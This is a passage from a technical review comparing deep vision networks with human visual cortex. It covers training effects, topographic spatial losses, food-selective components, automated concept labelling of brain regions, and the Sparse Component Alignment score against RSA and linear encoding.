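Training made the biggest difference. In the largest network, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, with 0.45 in the best voxel. Raugel and colleagues report that the score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. This makes learning sound faster than it was, because the untrained network already had a third of the final score, and the rise from 0.03 to 0.045 was only a quarter of the total improvement.

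Size mattered much less. Networks with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion weights had average correlations of 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107. A fifty-fold increase in size added 0.011, mostly in frontal regions far from V1. The figure of 0.09 for the largest network, which has 7 billion weights, is below all four, but it comes from a separate analysis and may not be comparable.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became better at predicting brain activity during training, but the network trained on everyday photographs did best in nearly all regions, even V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest this is because human brains have experience of everyday scenes but not of cells or satellite views. However, the people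 in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs, which would favour this network whatever the brain has learned. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help separate the two explanations.

An earlier paper, *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, 2021), also varied only the images, comparing networks of the same design that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, places or faces. Networks trained on a broad range of images predicted category-selective regions better than those trained only on faces. The face-only AlexNet that Prince and colleagues tested likewise performed poorly on the FFA. Training on varied images therefore seems more useful for predicting a region than training only on its preferred category. Prince and colleagues suggest further tests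 that keep the objective and design constant, using video from cameras worn by infants or photographs with all the faces blurred.

Changing a network's training task can affect its match with some brain regions and not others. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared a standard ImageNet network with two versions given further training, one biased towards animals and the other towards objects. It used representational similarity analysis and brain scans of 16 people. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, which contains many category-selective regions, the correlation with the brain was 0.18 for the animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased one and 0.08 for the original. The animal-biased network had no such advantage in the back part. The front part has a strong animal bias, so the network matched it better after acquiring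 a similar bias, though even the highest correlation was low.

Much of the match may not depend on such details. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions shared by many networks matched the brain best. Keeping only the most widely shared dimensions in each network, fewer than ten, hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain. Networks trained on different objectives may therefore predict the brain equally well because they learn the same few features, while the features distinctive to each network have little effect on the score.

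### How training changes the order of the layers

Raugel and colleagues also tested whether later layers match regions farther from V1. They found the layer that best predicted each of 15 regions, then correlated the layers' depths with the regions' distances from V1. The correlation was negative before training and about 0.4 by the end. DINOv3 therefore learns this order, which doesn't result automatically from stacking layers.

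They report that this correlation tends to be higher in larger networks, while Yang and colleagues found that DINOv2's hierarchy slope falls with size. These findings are compatible because the correlation measures how consistent the order is, and the slope measures how far apart the layers are. Suppose V1 matches a depth of 0.80, V2 and V3 match 0.82, the OPA matches 0.84 and the EBA matches 0.86. The correlation is almost exactly 1, but the slope is only 0.06. A large network could therefore keep the regions in the right order while placing all the matching features in a few late layers.

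Other differences could explain the disagreement. Raugel and colleagues included frontal regions, used straight-line distance from V1 as a rough proxy for a region's place in the hierarchy, and studied a different network. They didn't vary the training objective or the basic design, so we can't tell from their results whether training on captions causes CLIP's steep slope.

### Similar scores from different features

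Two networks that predict a region equally well may use different parts of the image. Luo, Yeung and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Brain Mapping with Dense Features*, using CLIP, DINOv2 and a version of SigLIP. They fitted an encoding model to each network's summary of the whole image, then applied each voxel's weights to the individual patches to map which parts of a photograph raise the voxel's predicted response. To reduce errors in the maps, they averaged over 51 shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph.

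The three networks had similar R² scores, though CLIP and SigLIP scored slightly higher than DINOv2. Their maps were also broadly similar, but DINOv2's followed visual similarity more than meaning. For the food region, its map of a pizza left out the toppings, and its map of a metal plate missed vegetables of a different colour. For the face region, its maps depended less on eyes, noses and mouths. On the 100 photographs that most activated each region, the maps from CLIP and SigLIP resembled each other more than either resembled DINOv2's.

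Luo and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 doesn't connect different-looking parts of an object because it wasn't trained on captions. This is plausible, since captions can use the word "pizza" for both the crust and the toppings, while DINOv2's training includes no names for them. But the three networks also differ in their training images and design, and Luo and colleagues judged the pizza and face examples by eye.

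The method may also suit CLIP better. Weights fitted to whole-image vectors only make sense for patch vectors if both kinds represent things in the same way. Luo and colleagues checked the patch vectors against labelled outlines for CLIP but not for DINOv2, so some of the gaps in DINOv2's maps could come from the conversion. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture on the same images, with and without captions.

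### Giving units a place on a sheet

In an ordinary network, the channels have no location. Channel 5 is no closer to channel 6 than to channel 500, and shuffling the channels makes no difference as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In the cortex, cells that respond alike tend to lie close together, which is why a scanner can find a face region. One explanation is that keeping cells that work together near each other saves wiring.

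Topographic networks imitate this arrangement. Researchers give each unit a fixed position on an imaginary sheet, then add a term to the training objective that penalises the network when nearby units respond differently. Because the positions are fixed, training can reduce this penalty only by changing what the units respond to.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, use this version of the penalty:

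spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(rᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ))

total loss = task loss + α · spatial loss

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the responses of units i and j, and pᵢⱼ is their closeness, 1 / (1 + distance). The outer correlation runs over all pairs of units in a small neighbourhood, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, two face units and one scene unit might occupy three neighbouring positions in a row. The face units' responses correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.1 with the scene unit's. Closeness is 0.5 for adjacent units and 0.33 for the two at the ends.

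| Order on the sheet | Correlation between similarity and closeness | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Face, face, scene | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Face, scene, face | −1 | 1 |

The penalty is lower when the face units are side by side, although it contains no information about faces. With thousands of units, the same penalty produces patches.

Margalit and colleagues used a similar penalty in their 2024 topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN). *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) follows their approach and trains a ResNet-18 on the SimCLR loss plus 0.25 times each layer's spatial loss.

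### Other ways to make patches

Researchers have also produced patches without directly comparing similarity and distance. Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, placed 4,096 units on a 64 by 64 grid and trained them to represent the features of an already trained AlexNet. Each unit's activity is its own signal, scaled by a factor that it largely shares with its neighbours. Nearby units therefore tend to be strongly active on the same images, even if their activity changes in opposite directions.

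The grid developed patches for faces, bodies and places, with some overlap between faces and bodies. Their size and relative positions were similar in four runs with different random starts. The topographic layer used no category labels, but its training images included many faces because they combined ImageNet with a collection of face photographs.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, also changed the network's basic design. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so its preferences can't vary with position. Their all-topographic network learns separate filters for each position, and a smoothness penalty keeps the weights of neighbouring units similar. Its first layer developed smooth maps of preferred edge orientation, as V1 does, and its last layer developed patches of units that respond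 to particular categories. The network also matched people's spatial biases in recognising objects better than convolutional networks did.

The 2025 version of *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* reports a control in which the same network without the smoothness penalty developed neither kind of map, so natural images and separate local filters were not enough to produce them.

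Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, also work with weights instead of responses. They lay out each layer's units on a sheet, blur the sheet, and reward the network for having weights that resemble the blurred version:

spatial loss = − average of cos(C, C′)

where C is the sheet of weights and C′ is the blurred copy. If neighbouring units have similar weights, blurring changes little and the cosine stays close to 1. When Deb and colleagues tested the resulting networks with the fLoc pictures, the maps of face and body selectivity were similar (0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those for faces and scenes tended to be opposites (−0.41). This resembles the brain, where face and body regions lie close together and the PPA lies apart from them.

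### The cost in accuracy

The penalty competes with the task, so we would expect some loss of performance. The table compares networks with and without a spatial term.

| Network | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN, as rebuilt by Keller and colleagues | Accuracy on ImageNet plus a face class | 45.5% | 40.5% |
| Topographic variational autoencoder | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
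| Topo-Omni, the 2026 model by AlKhamissi and colleagues | Accuracy on questions about images and sound | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Deb and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 3% for a TopoNet and 6% for the TDANN when both have their spatial penalties in the same places. With the strongest penalty they tried, accuracy fell by 25%. The TopoNet also predicted NSD voxels better, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.60 versus 0.54 for the TDANN. But only the TopoNet was trained on object labels, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the two penalties.

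There may be another cost. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, which is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the layer's activity along its i-th principal direction. Four directions with equal variance give 4, and a layer with nearly all its variance along one direction scores close to 1. Networks with smoother sheets had lower dimensionality, while accuracy had no significant relationship with it. So the units in a topographic network are more redundant. Lange and colleagues found that redundancy can make groups look more distinct without any greater division of labour, and a large face patch may similarly consist of many near-copies of a few features.

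Topo-Omni seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. AlKhamissi and colleagues placed all the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles images, sound and text, on one continuous sheet and trained it further on 4,364 videos. Neither the model's accuracy nor its ability to predict category-selective regions changed much. For example, the noise-corrected correlation for the first part of the FFA was 0.742 with the spatial penalty and 0.740 without it.

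The design helps to explain why the penalty does so little harm. After each layer, a square table of weights mixes the channels to produce the units on the sheet, and the inverse of that table turns them back into the original channels. Training can therefore rearrange the sheet, much as a rotation rearranges a layer's axes, without changing the rest of the network. The further training may have changed other parts of the model too, but it did not need to do so to produce patches.

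### Does a trained patch count as an emergent region?

*Beyond topography* (2025) argues that patches in such networks should not count as emergent, because they are "mandated by successful training itself". This is true of similar units sitting together, because a network that failed to put them together would have a high spatial loss.

The spatial penalty in Topo-Omni determined where selective units were, but had little effect on whether they existed or how closely they resembled a brain region. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Topo-Omni with a version that had the same further training but no spatial penalty. Both had similar numbers of selective units, with similarly strong preferences. The units formed large patches in Topo-Omni but were scattered over the sheet in the other version. The two versions also resembled human regions about equally in how they responded across ten kinds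 of stimulus, with average rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.49.

The penalty doesn't specify which categories get patches or which patches are neighbours, so these results could be more informative. But it brings units with similar responses together, so it will put face and body patches side by side if face and body units already respond alike. They may well, because photographs of faces usually show bodies too. We could check this by correlating the units' responses in an ordinary network without a sheet.

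The evidence would be stronger if a model reproduced spatial details that follow less directly from the similarity of the units, such as the number of face patches or their order along the cortex. Topo-Omni does not reproduce such details. It has no separate counterparts of the OFA and the FFA, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that it doesn't model the relative positions of human regions. It develops smooth maps of position in the visual field, but without the pinwheel patterns of the visual cortex.

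In defence of these models, something must also bring similar cells together in the brain, and the penalty is a hypothesis about what does. The experiments show that a pressure towards local similarity is enough to turn scattered selective units into patches, but not that the brain relies on the same pressure. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention several other possible influences, including chemical or other gradients during development and connections that exist before learning.

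They also report that the patches have a causal role. Suppressing the 10% most face-selective units in Topo-Omni's vision layers reduced face identification to almost zero and left the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects mostly intact. Suppressing meant subtracting the average difference between the units' responses to faces and to other things. This is more specific than switching the units off because it pushes the network away from "face" in particular. The same operation is possible in a network without patches, so the result supports a role for the selected units but not for their arrangement.

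A more demanding test is whether a topographic network can predict a brain region that nobody has described. AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped two-second pieces of film by content, used Topo-Omni's sheet to decide how finely to divide the groups, and looked for matching responses in scans of 83 people who had watched the films. They report two new networks of brain areas, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, one responding more strongly to animals and the other to natural landscapes. But all 105 landscape pieces came from a single film about mountain biking, and all 135 animal pieces from one nature documentary. The brain areas could be responding to the music, camera movement or excitement of either film. The next step is to repeat the test with landscapes and animals from many films.

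## Does a brain region stand for one concept?

Long-established brain regions, like the new landscape and animal areas, may respond to more than their names suggest. If a region responds to several concepts, a group of units that predicts its activity well could match any one of them, or only the combination.

### What a voxel adds up

According to NSF, the US National Science Foundation, a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose half of the neurons in a voxel respond only to faces and the other half only to food:

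| Photograph | Face neurons | Food neurons | Voxel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Pizza | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voxel responds equally to the portrait and the pizza, although none of its neurons do. A voxel full of neurons that respond at 4 to each image would look the same in the scanner. Because fLoc includes no images of food, it would label both voxels as face voxels.

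It seems normal for a brain region to respond to a mix of features. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* split the responses of face, body and scene areas into components and found that each area encodes several interpretable dimensions, even in its most selective voxels. Some of these dimensions separate categories, and others capture differences within a category.

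Neighbouring voxels can help separate the two kinds of neurons because they contain them in different proportions. If three quarters of a second voxel's neurons prefer faces, its response is 6 to the portrait and 2 to the pizza. NMF can then explain both voxels as mixtures of a pure face profile and a pure food profile. But two populations with the profiles (4, 4) and (6, 2) would explain these voxels just as well, so the result depends on whether other voxels are purer and on the algorithm's assumptions. Each component is an inference about a population of neurons that nobody has recorded from directly.

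### A component for food

*A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* (Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher, 2022) applied NMF to NSD responses from the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and includes the FFA and PPA. The algorithm received neither the photographs nor the positions of the voxels. It found about 20 components per person, and five of these were consistent across the first four people. Khosla and colleagues then preregistered their hypotheses and found the same five in the other four people. Together, the five explained about half of the repeatable variation in the second group's reliable voxels.

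To name the components, the researchers looked at the photographs that produced the strongest responses and asked people to rate how prominent each category was in every photograph. Four components responded more strongly when scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively, were more prominent. The third most consistent component unexpectedly responded to food. Its responses still had a correlation of 0.58 with the food ratings after removing the effects of colour, curvature and texture.

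Earlier studies may have missed food because single voxels mix the responses of different populations of neurons. The food component's correlation with the food ratings averaged 0.53, but the correlation was only 0.41 for the 1% of voxels with the most weight on that component. For faces, the component and its top voxels were about equally selective. Khosla and colleagues infer that food neurons share their voxels with other populations more than face neurons do. The lab had used a similar method to find a music component in the auditory cortex, and recordings from electrodes in the brain later confirmed a selective response to music. Khosla and colleagues report no such recordings for food.

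The food component is not simply a result of having many food photographs. Khosla and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal numbers of photographs from nine categories, including faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks and giraffes. Only faces and food produced strongly selective components, even though the food photographs were deliberately varied and those in the other categories looked much more alike.

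### How the test images shape the label

In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found two food-selective regions. They used NSD too, so both studies' results could depend on how food appears in that dataset's photographs.

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned six new people. They used 50 NSD photographs to locate the food-selective component in each person and then showed other pictures. The component again preferred food in NSD photographs, and its response hardly changed when the photographs were grey. The preference was weaker for views of tabletops and other spaces within reach, and they found none for objects cut out and placed on a white background. With six people, they could have missed a small effect. Still, "food in a setting" describes the component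 better than "food", and a study that used only cut-outs might not have found the component.

Whether a region seems selective for food also depends on the category used for comparison. Some earlier studies defined food areas by a stronger response to food than to tools, which excludes any area that responds to both. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) instead compared food and tools separately with animals. Of the area that responded to either food or tools, 43% responded to both in a region on the side of the visual cortex, and 36% did in a ventral region. They suggest that "food selectivity" may reflect how people handle objects. The ventral result supports this less strongly, because other objects also activated that region more than animals did.

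### Clustering voxels by what they help to decode

Efird, Zylberberg and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain*, looked for groups of voxels that recur across people. For each NSD participant, they trained a linear decoder, which predicts a photograph's CLIP vector of 512 numbers from the voxels, the reverse of what an encoding model does. Each voxel therefore has 512 weights, which form a direction in CLIP's space. This let them compare voxels from different people without aligning their brains or showing everyone the same photographs.

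The clustering method starts from voxels that have similar voxels in at least three other people. It links those that are close enough, then adds other nearby voxels. To interpret a cluster, Efird and colleagues looked at the photographs closest to its average direction and those closest to the opposite direction.

The photographs at the negative end of a cluster can change how it is interpreted. One cluster, spread over parts of the FFA, PPA and V4, had mostly food at the positive end. But some of the positive photographs were colourful and contained no food, and the negative ones were all greyscale, so Efird and colleagues suggest that the cluster responds to colour. A second cluster had soft, often round food at one end and buses and buildings at the other.

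The abstract describes these as two clusters of food images, one driven by colour and the other by shape, but the researchers interpret neither cluster as specific to food. They also found the two clusters at different distance settings, so food did not split in two at a single level. The published version, *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and Their Negations in the Brain* (Efird, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), keeps the colour cluster but no longer reports the shape-driven food cluster.

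The colour interpretation seems to conflict with the greyscale result from Fang and colleagues, but the two teams may have studied partly different neurons. Khosla and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between the map of their food component and a map of responses to colour, so many voxels could contain both food-selective and colour-selective neurons.

Decoder weights can also be misleading. Suppose voxel 1 carries a colour signal plus noise from the person's breathing, and voxel 2 carries only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1 to cancel the noise, which gives voxel 2 a strong negative weight for colour even though colour has no effect on it.

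The body clusters suggest that one region can contain several concepts. In and around the EBA, Efird and colleagues found separate clusters for legs, hands, groups of people, leaping, and crouching or lying down.

### BrainExplore

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search. Working on one region in one person at a time, they split the responses into patterns, each a set of weights over the region's voxels. They used PCA, NMF, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. NSD has only about 10,000 measured responses per person, so they added predicted responses to 120,000 more photographs.

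They then labelled the patterns automatically:

1. For each region and method, CLIP picks the 40 patterns whose top photographs are most alike.
2. A vision-language model describes the top 16 photographs of each pattern, and a language model suggests what they have in common. After merging near-duplicates, this gives a list of about 1,300 concepts.
3. For every photograph, CLIP shortlists 300 concepts. A vision-language model decides whether each one is present and checks every "yes" again.
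4. For any pattern, the program takes the 0.2% of photographs that activate it most and calculates what share of them show each concept. It raises the score of rare concepts by a factor of up to 2, then averages the scores from measured and predicted responses.

Wasserman and colleagues choose each pattern's concept on one half of the photographs and score it on the other half, which is one of the controls that SAE-BrainMap lacked. But the threshold for an "interpretable" pattern, a score of 0.5, is fairly low. Half of the measured photographs is about 5,000, so the top 0.2% is 10 photographs. If 3 of those 10 show a frisbee and the concept gets the full bonus, the measured score is 0.6. With a predicted score of 0.5, the pattern passes as a "frisbee" pattern, although the other 7 photographs have no frisbee.

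These are the results with predicted responses included. The concept counts are averages over the eight people.

| Method | Concepts above 0.5 | Concepts above 0.8 | Patterns above 0.5 | Patterns above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 86 | 16 | 5,905 | 291 |
| NMF | 61 | 10 | 19 | 2 |
| ICA | 207 | 35 | 305 | 61 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 219 | 51 | 15,748 | 617 |
| Sparse autoencoders and ICA | 250 | 58 | 16,051 | 679 |

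The 16,051 patterns cover only about 250 concepts, an average of dozens per concept. Nearly 6,000 single voxels also pass without any decomposition. With measured responses alone, the combined method finds 105 concepts above 0.5 and 18 above 0.8. As with SAE-BrainMap, random mixtures would be a useful baseline.

When Wasserman and colleagues scored the average response across each region, the results fit their textbook roles: people and faces in the FFA, actions and sports in the EBA, and places in the PPA. The individual patterns within each region are more varied. Those in the EBA include surfing, tennis, jumping, brushing teeth, hands and neckties. Those in the PPA include landscapes, stone buildings and kitchens, but also screens, collages and healthy food.

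About 19% of the listed concepts have a pattern in the EBA, 14% in the PPA and 9% in the FFA. Even the FFA has patterns for more than 100 concepts, but many of these concepts overlap. One surfing photograph in the paper has the labels "surfer", "surfboard", "surfing", "waves" and "foam", so one pattern could account for several concepts.

To measure consistency across people, Wasserman and colleagues calculated the intersection over union of the lists of concepts found in the same region:

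| Region | Two people | Four people | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| PPA | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| FFA | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Lists from different regions also overlap, so the researchers compared these numbers with a baseline in which they picked a region at random for each person. The EBA scored above this baseline for every group size, the PPA only for groups of four and eight, and the FFA only for all eight people. The 0.73 for two people's FFAs is therefore little evidence that the FFA in particular has the same concepts in both.

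*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) also reports only a partial match between concepts and regions. Several animal concepts have positive weights in face and body regions, but the sheep concept does not show this pattern. The zebra concept is concentrated in the PPA, a place region, yet its average weight there is negative.

### Taking the concept out of the picture

A pattern whose top photographs all show surfing might respond to surfing, to waves or to a body leaning sideways. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), by much of the BrainExplore team, presents BrainTRACE, a program that tests whether a response depends on the concept itself.

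For surfing, it generates pictures of people surfing and related pictures without surfing, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing. It also edits some of the surfing pictures to remove the surfing while changing as little else as possible. An encoding model then predicts each voxel's response to all these pictures.

Suppose a voxel's average predicted response is 2.0 for surfing, 2.2 for the ten related pictures that activate it most, and 1.9 for the most activating edit of each surfing picture. Subtracting the second and third numbers from the first gives −0.2 and 0.1. The average of these differences, the specificity score, is −0.05, so the voxel fails the specificity test.

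Golbari and colleagues applied the test to regions that MindSimulator chose, an earlier method that picks the voxels with the strongest predicted response to a concept. The surfing region failed because it still responded strongly to the related and edited pictures. A text region passed when BrainTRACE chose the voxels by specificity as well as activation. Its response dropped when the edits replaced the writing on signs with shapes.

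Across 260 concepts in one participant, only 26.6% of MindSimulator's apparent matches passed the test. Golbari and colleagues call the other 73.4% false positives, but the test is strict enough to reject some real preferences. Suppose a region's average response is 1.0 to a concept and 0.5 to 100 related pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the responses follow a bell curve, the ten strongest responses to related pictures average about 1.4. Half of the test compares the region's average response to the concept with that 1.4, so the region would fail by 0.4 even though it responds twice as strongly, on average, to the concept as to the related pictures.

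Choosing voxels by specificity gave better results. BrainTRACE withheld some concepts for lack of evidence; 38.7% passed the final test and 23% failed. If these are shares of all 260 concepts, more than a third of the matches it accepted failed the test.

The encoding model is the main weakness. It was trained on NSD, where surfers nearly always appear with waves, so the data contain little information about how a voxel responds to one without the other. The predicted response to an edited picture could therefore depend more on the model than on the brain. Golbari and colleagues checked related pictures against real scans by comparing each region's score for its own concept with its scores for other concepts. Of 260 cases, 47 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Many concepts had too few suitable photographs for a good test, and nobody has scanned people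 looking at the edited pictures.

### When a network supplies the labels

Several of these studies use CLIP or a similar network to describe what parts of the brain respond to. This creates a problem if researchers then compare the brain with that network. Suppose some voxels respond to things people can grasp, but CLIP mainly groups pictures by whether they contain food. A method that describes voxels in CLIP's terms may label these voxels "food". If a researcher then finds that CLIP's food features match these voxels, part of the agreement comes from the labelling.

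| Study | How it finds groups or regions | How it names or tests them |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla and colleagues | NMF on measured responses | Human ratings |
| Fang and colleagues | The same component in new scans | Measured responses to controlled pictures |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Measured responses to food, tools and animals | Chosen categories and human judgements |
| Efird and colleagues | Decoder weights in CLIP's space | People look at photographs and their opposites |
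| Wasserman and colleagues | Measured and predicted responses | CLIP, language and vision-language models |
| Golbari and colleagues | Mostly predicted responses | Generated pictures and vision-language models |

The first three avoid the problem in their main results, but Khosla and colleagues used CLIP later, in an encoding model of the food component. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through it, and the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all contained food. But a search for the strongest responses misses food pictures that get weak ones, such as the cut-outs that Fang and colleagues later tested.

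*BrainExplore* only partly avoids the problem. Its decompositions of measured responses use no image features or labels, but CLIP helps decide which concepts are on the list and which of them can apply to each photograph.

Another way to avoid this problem is to describe regions using human judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66 dimensions from people's judgements of how similar objects are. It fits each region's responses with these dimensions, then searches 26,107 photographs for those that best match the region's profile. For V1 to V3, it finds images with fine, colourful, repeating details, which fits what researchers already knew about these areas. These dimensions can also miss features that a region may respond to but people ignore when they judge similarity, but the gaps don't come from the network under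 test.

If a CLIP feature predicts a voxel's measured responses to new photographs, that result holds even if the voxel's label is circular because it came from CLIP. But claiming that CLIP and the brain share the concept "food" also requires evidence from outside CLIP that the voxel responds to food.

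## Does a high match score show shared organisation?

The two most common match scores, from linear encoding models and from representational similarity analysis (RSA), can be high whether or not a network and the brain organise information in the same way. For example, a CLIP feature might predict how a voxel responds to new photographs, and independent evidence might confirm that the voxel responds to food. CLIP and the brain would then share information about food, but the brain could have a population of neurons for food while CLIP spreads the same information over hundreds of channels.

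### High scores without matching units

Imagine a brain with one face voxel and one place voxel, and a network whose two units mix the same signals:

| Photograph | Face voxel | Place voxel | Unit 1 (sum) | Unit 2 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Street | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Friends in a kitchen | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of unit 1's response plus half of unit 2's equals the face voxel's response to every photograph, and half of unit 1's response minus half of unit 2's equals the place voxel's. A linear encoding model therefore gets an R² of 1 for both voxels, even though neither unit is a face unit or a place unit.

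RSA also gives a perfect score. In the brain, the portrait is at a distance of 5.7 from the street and 4 from the kitchen. In the network, these distances are 8 and 5.7. Every distance in the network is 1.41 times the matching distance in the brain, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of 1.

With only two units, each still has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each voxel. A random rotation of hundreds of channels would leave hardly any resemblance between single units and voxels, but both match scores would stay perfect.

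Redundant units affect the two scores differently. If the network had 100 copies of unit 1, a linear model could divide the weight among them and predict the voxels as well as before. In RSA, the copies would dominate the distances. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that two systems with exactly the same kinds of unit can get very different RSA results if they have different numbers of copies of each. Scanning one part of a region more densely than the rest has a similar effect. According to *Representation Biases*, networks also represent some features more strongly than others because those features are simpler or more common in the training data, which can bias comparisons with brains. So a low RSA score is also weak evidence about organisation.

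### How Sparse Component Alignment works

Marvi and colleagues designed a score that does depend on the axes. They call it Sparse Component Alignment (SCA), and it uses the Bayesian NMF they had chosen for its sensitivity to rotation:

1. NMF splits the responses of a brain area or a network layer into 20 components. They repeat this 50 times from different random starts.
2. In each run, they assign every photograph to the component that responds to it most.
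3. For every pair of photographs, they calculate the share of runs in which both have the same top component.
4. They correlate these shares between the brain and the network.

Here is an invented example with four photographs, which make six pairs:

| Pair | Brain | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, crowd | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen, street | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Portrait, kitchen | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
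| Crowd, street | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Portrait, street | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Crowd, kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The brain and network 1 both separate people from places, and their SCA score is 0.98. Network 2 separates indoor from outdoor photographs, and its score with the brain is −0.41. Network 2 might still contain all the information about people and places. If so, a linear model could predict brain responses from it.

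To check that SCA depends on the axes, Marvi and colleagues rotated simulated data by 2 to 9 degrees in a growing number of planes. SCA fell as the rotations became larger or more numerous, while the rotated data's RSA similarity to the original stayed high.

SCA loses some information because it keeps only each photograph's top component. A photograph that activates a face component at 5 and a food component at 4.9 counts only as a face photograph.

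### Three streams, one network

Marvi and colleagues applied this to the four people who completed NSD, comparing three streams of high-level visual cortex. The ventral stream, which includes the FFA and PPA, supports object recognition. The lateral stream, on the side of the brain, processes motion and social information. The dorsal stream, towards the top, helps guide actions.

They kept the components that were most consistent across the four people, then correlated each component's responses to 1,000 photographs with people's ratings of the same photographs. Raters judged, for example, how prominent hands were or how much motion an image implied. The numbers are these correlations.

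| Stream | Components |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
| Lateral | Implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, spaces within reach 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | Implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

NMF uses only the responses, so the differences between the streams come from the data. The names fit some components much better than others, and the dorsal stream also had components that were hard to interpret.

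If the streams respond to such different things, one network should not match all three equally well. These are the scores for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear encoding, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The measures have different scales, so numbers can only be compared within a row. Linear encoding gives the ventral and lateral streams the same score and the dorsal stream a slightly higher one. With SCA, the ventral score is four times the lateral score and three times the dorsal score. The lateral and dorsal scores are close to those of an untrained network. Six trained networks showed a similar pattern.

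Linear encoding can't detect the network's closer match to the ventral stream because it is unaffected by rotation. Marvi and colleagues write that the same is true of standard measures in general, but RSA is also unaffected by rotation and still shows a clearly closer match to the ventral stream. SCA increases a difference that RSA already shows, so sensitivity to the axes can't be the whole explanation.

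The lateral and dorsal scores could also be low because these streams differ between people. If two people's dorsal streams had an SCA score of only 0.1 with each other, a network's 0.058 would be quite good, but Marvi and colleagues don't report SCA scores between people. NSD's still photographs may also produce weaker or less consistent responses in streams that process motion and action.

### Do the components match one to one?

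Marvi and colleagues used a second measure that tests more directly for shared axes. It pairs each brain component with one network component, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation. Similarity by this measure was only modest in all three streams.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a brain component and a network component both respond to faces more than any other component does. The same photographs will be grouped under both, which raises the SCA score. But if the brain component responds most to smiling faces and the network component to large ones, their responses to individual photographs may correlate only weakly. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the network and the brain divide photographs into similar broad kinds, at least in the ventral stream. It gives weaker support to the claim that they have similar "axes of neural tuning".

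The training objective made little difference to the components. The six trained networks included AlexNet, ResNet-50 and vision transformers, some trained with object labels and others with SimCLR, MoCo or DINO. All six had components for a few categories, such as faces, scenes, words and various animals, while the untrained network's components seemed to respond to low-level features. But Marvi and colleagues judged these components by eye, and all six trained networks had learned from ImageNet, so the shared training images could have made the components alike.

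### Evidence for shared preferred axes

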